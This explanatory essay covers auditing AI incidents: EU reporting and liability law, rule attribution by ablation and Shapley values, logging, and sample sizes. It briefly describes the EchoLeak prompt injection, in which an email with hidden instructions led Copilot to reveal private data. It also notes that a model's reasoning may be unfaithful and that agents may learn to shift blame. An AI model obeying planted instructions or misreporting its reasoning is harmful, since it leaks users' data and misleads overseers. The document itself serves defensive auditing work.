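Step 3 can matter legally as well as scientifically. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The law firm Freshfields explains that they have at most 15 days, 10 if someone died, and two for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must also investigate, but they must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Deleting suspect lines from the only copy of a prompt could be such a change. If another company runs the model, the auditor will also need that company to keep the old version available.

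Steps 4 and 5 are much easier if engineers have built an off switch for each component. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) describes a business system with separate switches for several safety layers, including permission filtering and validation. One layer has no switch because the system enforces it where the data is stored. The paper compares only the combined effect of the layers and leaves tests of single layers for later. In those planned tests, the researchers would switch off each layer only in the scenarios it is meant for. That saves time, but it could miss cases where one layer makes up for another's mistakes.

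An auditor should also check that each configuration contains what it is supposed to. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested which part of a harmful request determines whether an AI agent accepts it. The study divided requests into a topic, an operation and a specific detail, and used GPT-4o to write all the versions with one or more parts neutralised or removed. Automated checks then confirmed that the right parts were present or missing. Only 147 of the 296 requests had three separable parts, so the results apply only to those. Prompts will also contain lines that cannot be separated, and an auditor should list them.

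A factorial design can leave out half of the configurations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* does this with eight configurations that keep interactions between pairs of components from distorting each component's average effect. With four rules, an audit can get the same property by testing only the configurations with an even number of rules in force: none, all four and the six pairs. However, interactions among three rules can still distort the averages, and the audit can't distinguish the interaction between the first two rules from the interaction between the last two.

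When methods disagree, an auditor should report the separate scores instead of averaging them. The joking tone (T) scores 12 by leave-one-out, 0 when tested alone and 5 as a Shapley share. Together, these scores show that the tone does harm only when the assistant also gives exact figures.

Testing can continue after the repair. For any change that might make Claude Code less capable, Anthropic now plans a period of observation and broader tests, followed by a gradual release. If a company chooses at random which users get a new line first, a gradual release is also an experiment under real conditions.

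### What to log

An auditor can replay an incident only if somebody kept the right records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend keeping the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and the code that connects the model to its tools. For the shop, the most important records would be:

- the complete text the model received, including the system prompt, the user's messages and anything that tools returned
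- the model's replies and actions, and its written reasoning if it produced any
- each filter's decision, with the time and the version of the filter
- the version of the model, the sampling settings and any random seed
- the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it
- a dated history of changes to the prompt, the model and the surrounding code

A replay has to start with the tools in the same state as in the original run. If an agent emptied a shopping basket, for example, the auditor has to fill it again. A model's written reasoning is useful but isn't always a faithful account of how it reached its answer.

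Ezell and colleagues illustrate the lack of records with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private information. Public notices describe the flaw, but outsiders can't determine why the defences missed the instructions or whether the model recognised them as malicious. They would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the history of Copilot's defences.

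Keeping everything forever would be expensive and bad for privacy. At the time of the paper, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Ezell and colleagues suggest a similar default, extended for riskier uses or when an investigation begins. If a customer complains after two months, the records may already be gone. The shop could at least keep every version of its prompt and settings indefinitely, since they take up little space and contain no customer data.

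### How many conversations to run

Suppose the shop wants to confirm that deleting T lowers the harm rate from 30 per 1,000 to 18. By convention, researchers often accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when a change has no effect, and want an 80% chance, called 80% power, of detecting an effect that is real. If the shop uses different conversations for each configuration, it needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

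conversations for each. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. With p₁ = 0.030 and p₂ = 0.018, the terms in square brackets add up to 0.0468 and the squared difference is 0.000144. The answer is about 2,550 conversations per configuration, or 5,100 in all.

The shop can do better by running the same conversations under both configurations. Some customers are at risk under either prompt and most are at risk under neither, so comparing each conversation with itself removes much of the random variation. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for this case, which subtracts

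2ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

from the terms in square brackets. Here ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes of a conversation. If it is 0.5, the shop needs about 1,310 conversations. The highest correlation possible with these two rates is 0.77, which reduces the number to about 650. The shop is in this position because deleting T never harms anyone.

The shop's original test shows how much it matters to run both prompts on the same conversations. If each prompt had its own set of 1,000 conversations, a fall from 30 harmed customers to 18 would not be statistically significant at the 5% level. When both prompts are run on the same 1,000 conversations, deleting T prevents harm to 12 customers and causes no new harm. If the deletion had been equally likely to help or harm, all 12 changes would go the same way only once in 2,048 tries.

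Kotawala found that many neighbouring models on two public rankings of language models were too close for the tests to separate reliably. Across 40 pairwise comparisons on one of the rankings, using the same questions for both models typically cut the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15. Several common calculators give the number for an unpaired test. Kotawala warns against multiplying that number by 1 − ρ, because with some calculators this gives half the correct answer. In the shop's case, with a correlation of 0.5, the mistake would give about 630 conversations instead of 1,310.

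If replies vary from run to run, an auditor can also average several replies to each message. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that variation in a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On a test of 164 programming questions, the smallest difference that an ordinary comparison of two models could detect was about 11 percentage points. Using the same questions and averaging many answers could detect differences of 2 to 4 points.

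Extra replies don't count as extra conversations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that if questions vary evenly in difficulty, averaging two answers to each question reduces the variance by a third, averaging four reduces it by half, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its replies are, to get steadier results, because that changes the system being tested and can increase the variation between questions.

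Using similar conversations can also make a result look more certain than it is. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true uncertainty was about three times as large as the usual formula gave. If the shop had written its 1,000 test conversations by slightly varying 50 originals, they might provide little more information than 50 conversations.

The number of conversations needed grows quickly with the number of rules. Testing all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 configurations of 20 rules, at 2,550 conversations each, would take about 2.7 billion conversations. Testing only the full prompt, each single removal and each pair of removals takes 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 configurations, or about 538,000 conversations.

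An auditor who tests 20 harmless rules at the 5% level will get one false alarm on average. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by 20, which raises the number of independent conversations needed per configuration from 2,550 to about 4,850.

Interactions are even harder to detect. With D in force, the interaction between T and W is 6 per 1,000. Detecting it would take about 13,200 conversations per configuration if each configuration used different conversations, or about 3,900 if they all used the same ones. The shop's 1,000 were enough to establish T's effect but not this interaction. An auditor with a small budget should report this limit and perhaps test only the pairs that look most dangerous.

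### Who pays

When several companies contribute to an injury, the law can divide the cost among them in two main ways. Under proportionate liability, each company pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, as with the $100 bottle, one company may have to pay everything and can then try to recover part of it from the others.

Suppose three companies supplied the software behind T, W and D, and a court finds all three liable for the €60,000 the customer lost in the single incident. Under the Shapley shares, D's supplier would owe €40,000 and the others €10,000 each. If D's supplier goes bankrupt, the customer gets €20,000 from the other two under proportionate liability. Under joint and several liability, the customer can demand the full €60,000 from T's supplier, which may recover some of it from W's supplier but probably little from D's.

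The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) imposes joint and several liability for defective products, including software, that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The shares could matter when a company that has paid an injured person seeks repayment from the others under national law. But a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its own product can agree in the contract not to seek repayment from that company.

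An injured customer may not need to know which rule caused the harm. The customer has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, so a prompt whose lines are dangerous only together could make the whole assistant defective. Courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with the product. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, as a safety filter's is, they must consider any failure to prevent it.

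Under the European Union's directive, a court can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence if a customer presents a plausible case, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the customer need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The company can try to rebut these presumptions, and a good set of replays would help. A company without logs has nothing to disclose and little evidence for a rebuttal. Customers generally have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, within an overall limit of ten years from when the product went on sale, so a company that deletes its records after 30 days may lack the evidence it needs to defend itself.

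Causal tests could matter most to a company that supplied only one component. It isn't liable if it proves that the defect came from the larger product's design or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. The supplier of a language model might show that its model gave safe answers until the shop added its three rules. The shop couldn't reduce what it owed the customer because an outsider, such as someone who tampered with a data sheet, also contributed to the harm, but it might owe less if the customer was partly at fault.

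Only natural persons can claim under these rules, mainly for injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, so the shop couldn't use them to recover the money its refund agent paid to the thief. The EU withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the many companies behind an AI system. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European lawmakers remain divided over bringing such rules back.

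### Paying for losses further along a chain

Liability also affects what people do next. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues, 2026) studies supply networks in which one company can't meet all its commitments. It has to cancel one contract, the company on the other end has to cancel one of its own, and so on until the chain reaches a final customer. Each company chooses which contract to cancel, and the aim is to minimize the total loss.

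Making each company pay only for the loss it causes directly can lead to a much larger total loss. Suppose a supplier has to cancel one of two orders. Cancelling a final customer's order causes a loss of €12,000. Cancelling a manufacturer's order causes a direct loss of €10,000, but it also forces the manufacturer to cancel another order, which causes a further €10,000 loss. A supplier that pays only for direct losses will cancel the manufacturer's order, and the total loss will be €20,000 instead of €12,000.

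The paper proves that only one kind of payment rule meets four conditions in networks where no intermediate company lies on every possible chain of cancellations. The rule must lead companies acting in their own interest to choose the cheapest chain. Payments may depend only on losses that actually happened. It must be impossible for two companies to gain by colluding, and doubling all the losses must double all the payments. Under this kind of rule, each company pays a fixed percentage of the total loss, set in advance from the structure of the network.

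To choose the percentages, they suggest giving every possible chain equal weight and dividing that weight equally among the companies on it, excluding the final customer. These percentages are the Shapley value of a related game. In the example, the supplier is alone on one chain and shares the other with the manufacturer, so the supplier pays 3/4 and the manufacturer pays 1/4. Cancelling the final customer's order now costs the supplier €9,000, while cancelling the manufacturer's order costs it €15,000, so the supplier cancels the final customer's order, which is also cheaper overall.

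The manufacturer then pays €3,000 for a loss it had nothing to do with. Companies might agree to that in a contract, but it would be a strange result in court. The model also assumes that the disruption will happen anyway, so it doesn't cover prevention. The researchers exclude losses that might have happened because they are hard to verify. Software replays can often verify such losses, so the case for excluding them is weaker there. The warning about direct losses still applies to teams of AI agents. If a company penalises each agent only for errors in its own output, an agent may learn to pass its problems on.

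### How rule authors could game the result

Once money or blame depends on an audit, people who write rules have a reason to write them so that they score well.

| Method | How an author could lower a rule's score | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Write the rule twice | Remove similar lines together |
| Adding each rule alone | Split the rule into lines that do nothing alone | Remove each line from the full prompt |
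| Actual causation | Choose convenient log fields, or call a risky practice normal | Try other fields, and use a standard older than the incident |
| Degree of responsibility | Add backups, so that more changes are necessary | Count duplicates as one rule |
| Shapley value | Duplicate the rule, or have it counted as part of the baseline | Group the copies, and let an outsider set the baseline |
| Dividends | Make the harm depend on another team's rule | Ask what each author knew at the time |
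| Guardrail tests | Choose test cases that the guardrail catches | Use new cases that somebody else has chosen |

Testing each rule by leave-one-out and by adding it alone exposes simple duplication and splitting. But an author could defeat both tests by splitting a rule into two halves and writing each half twice. Deleting any one of the four lines then changes nothing, and neither does adding any one of them alone. Removing the lines in pairs would still expose this, because the harm stops when both copies of the same half are gone. With three copies of each half, the auditor would have to remove three lines at once, so it is better to look for repeated instructions before testing.

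An author could also move the instruction from the prompt to a tool's description, a worked example or the model's training data. If the auditor lists only prompt lines, the instruction won't get a score.

Fixed percentages are harder to manipulate after an incident, because they don't depend on who did what. But companies could still change the network beforehand. If the manufacturer in the supply example were two companies, one after the other, they would be two of the three companies on that chain and would together pay 1/3 of any loss. Merging would cut their share to 1/4 without making anything safer.

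Few people would bother with any of this if an audit decided only what to repair. A company could keep the inquiry into repairs separate from the one that divides the costs, as air accident investigators do. Both inquiries would need the same frozen copy and logs, but the people who wrote the rules shouldn't choose the groups, the baseline or the test conversations for either.
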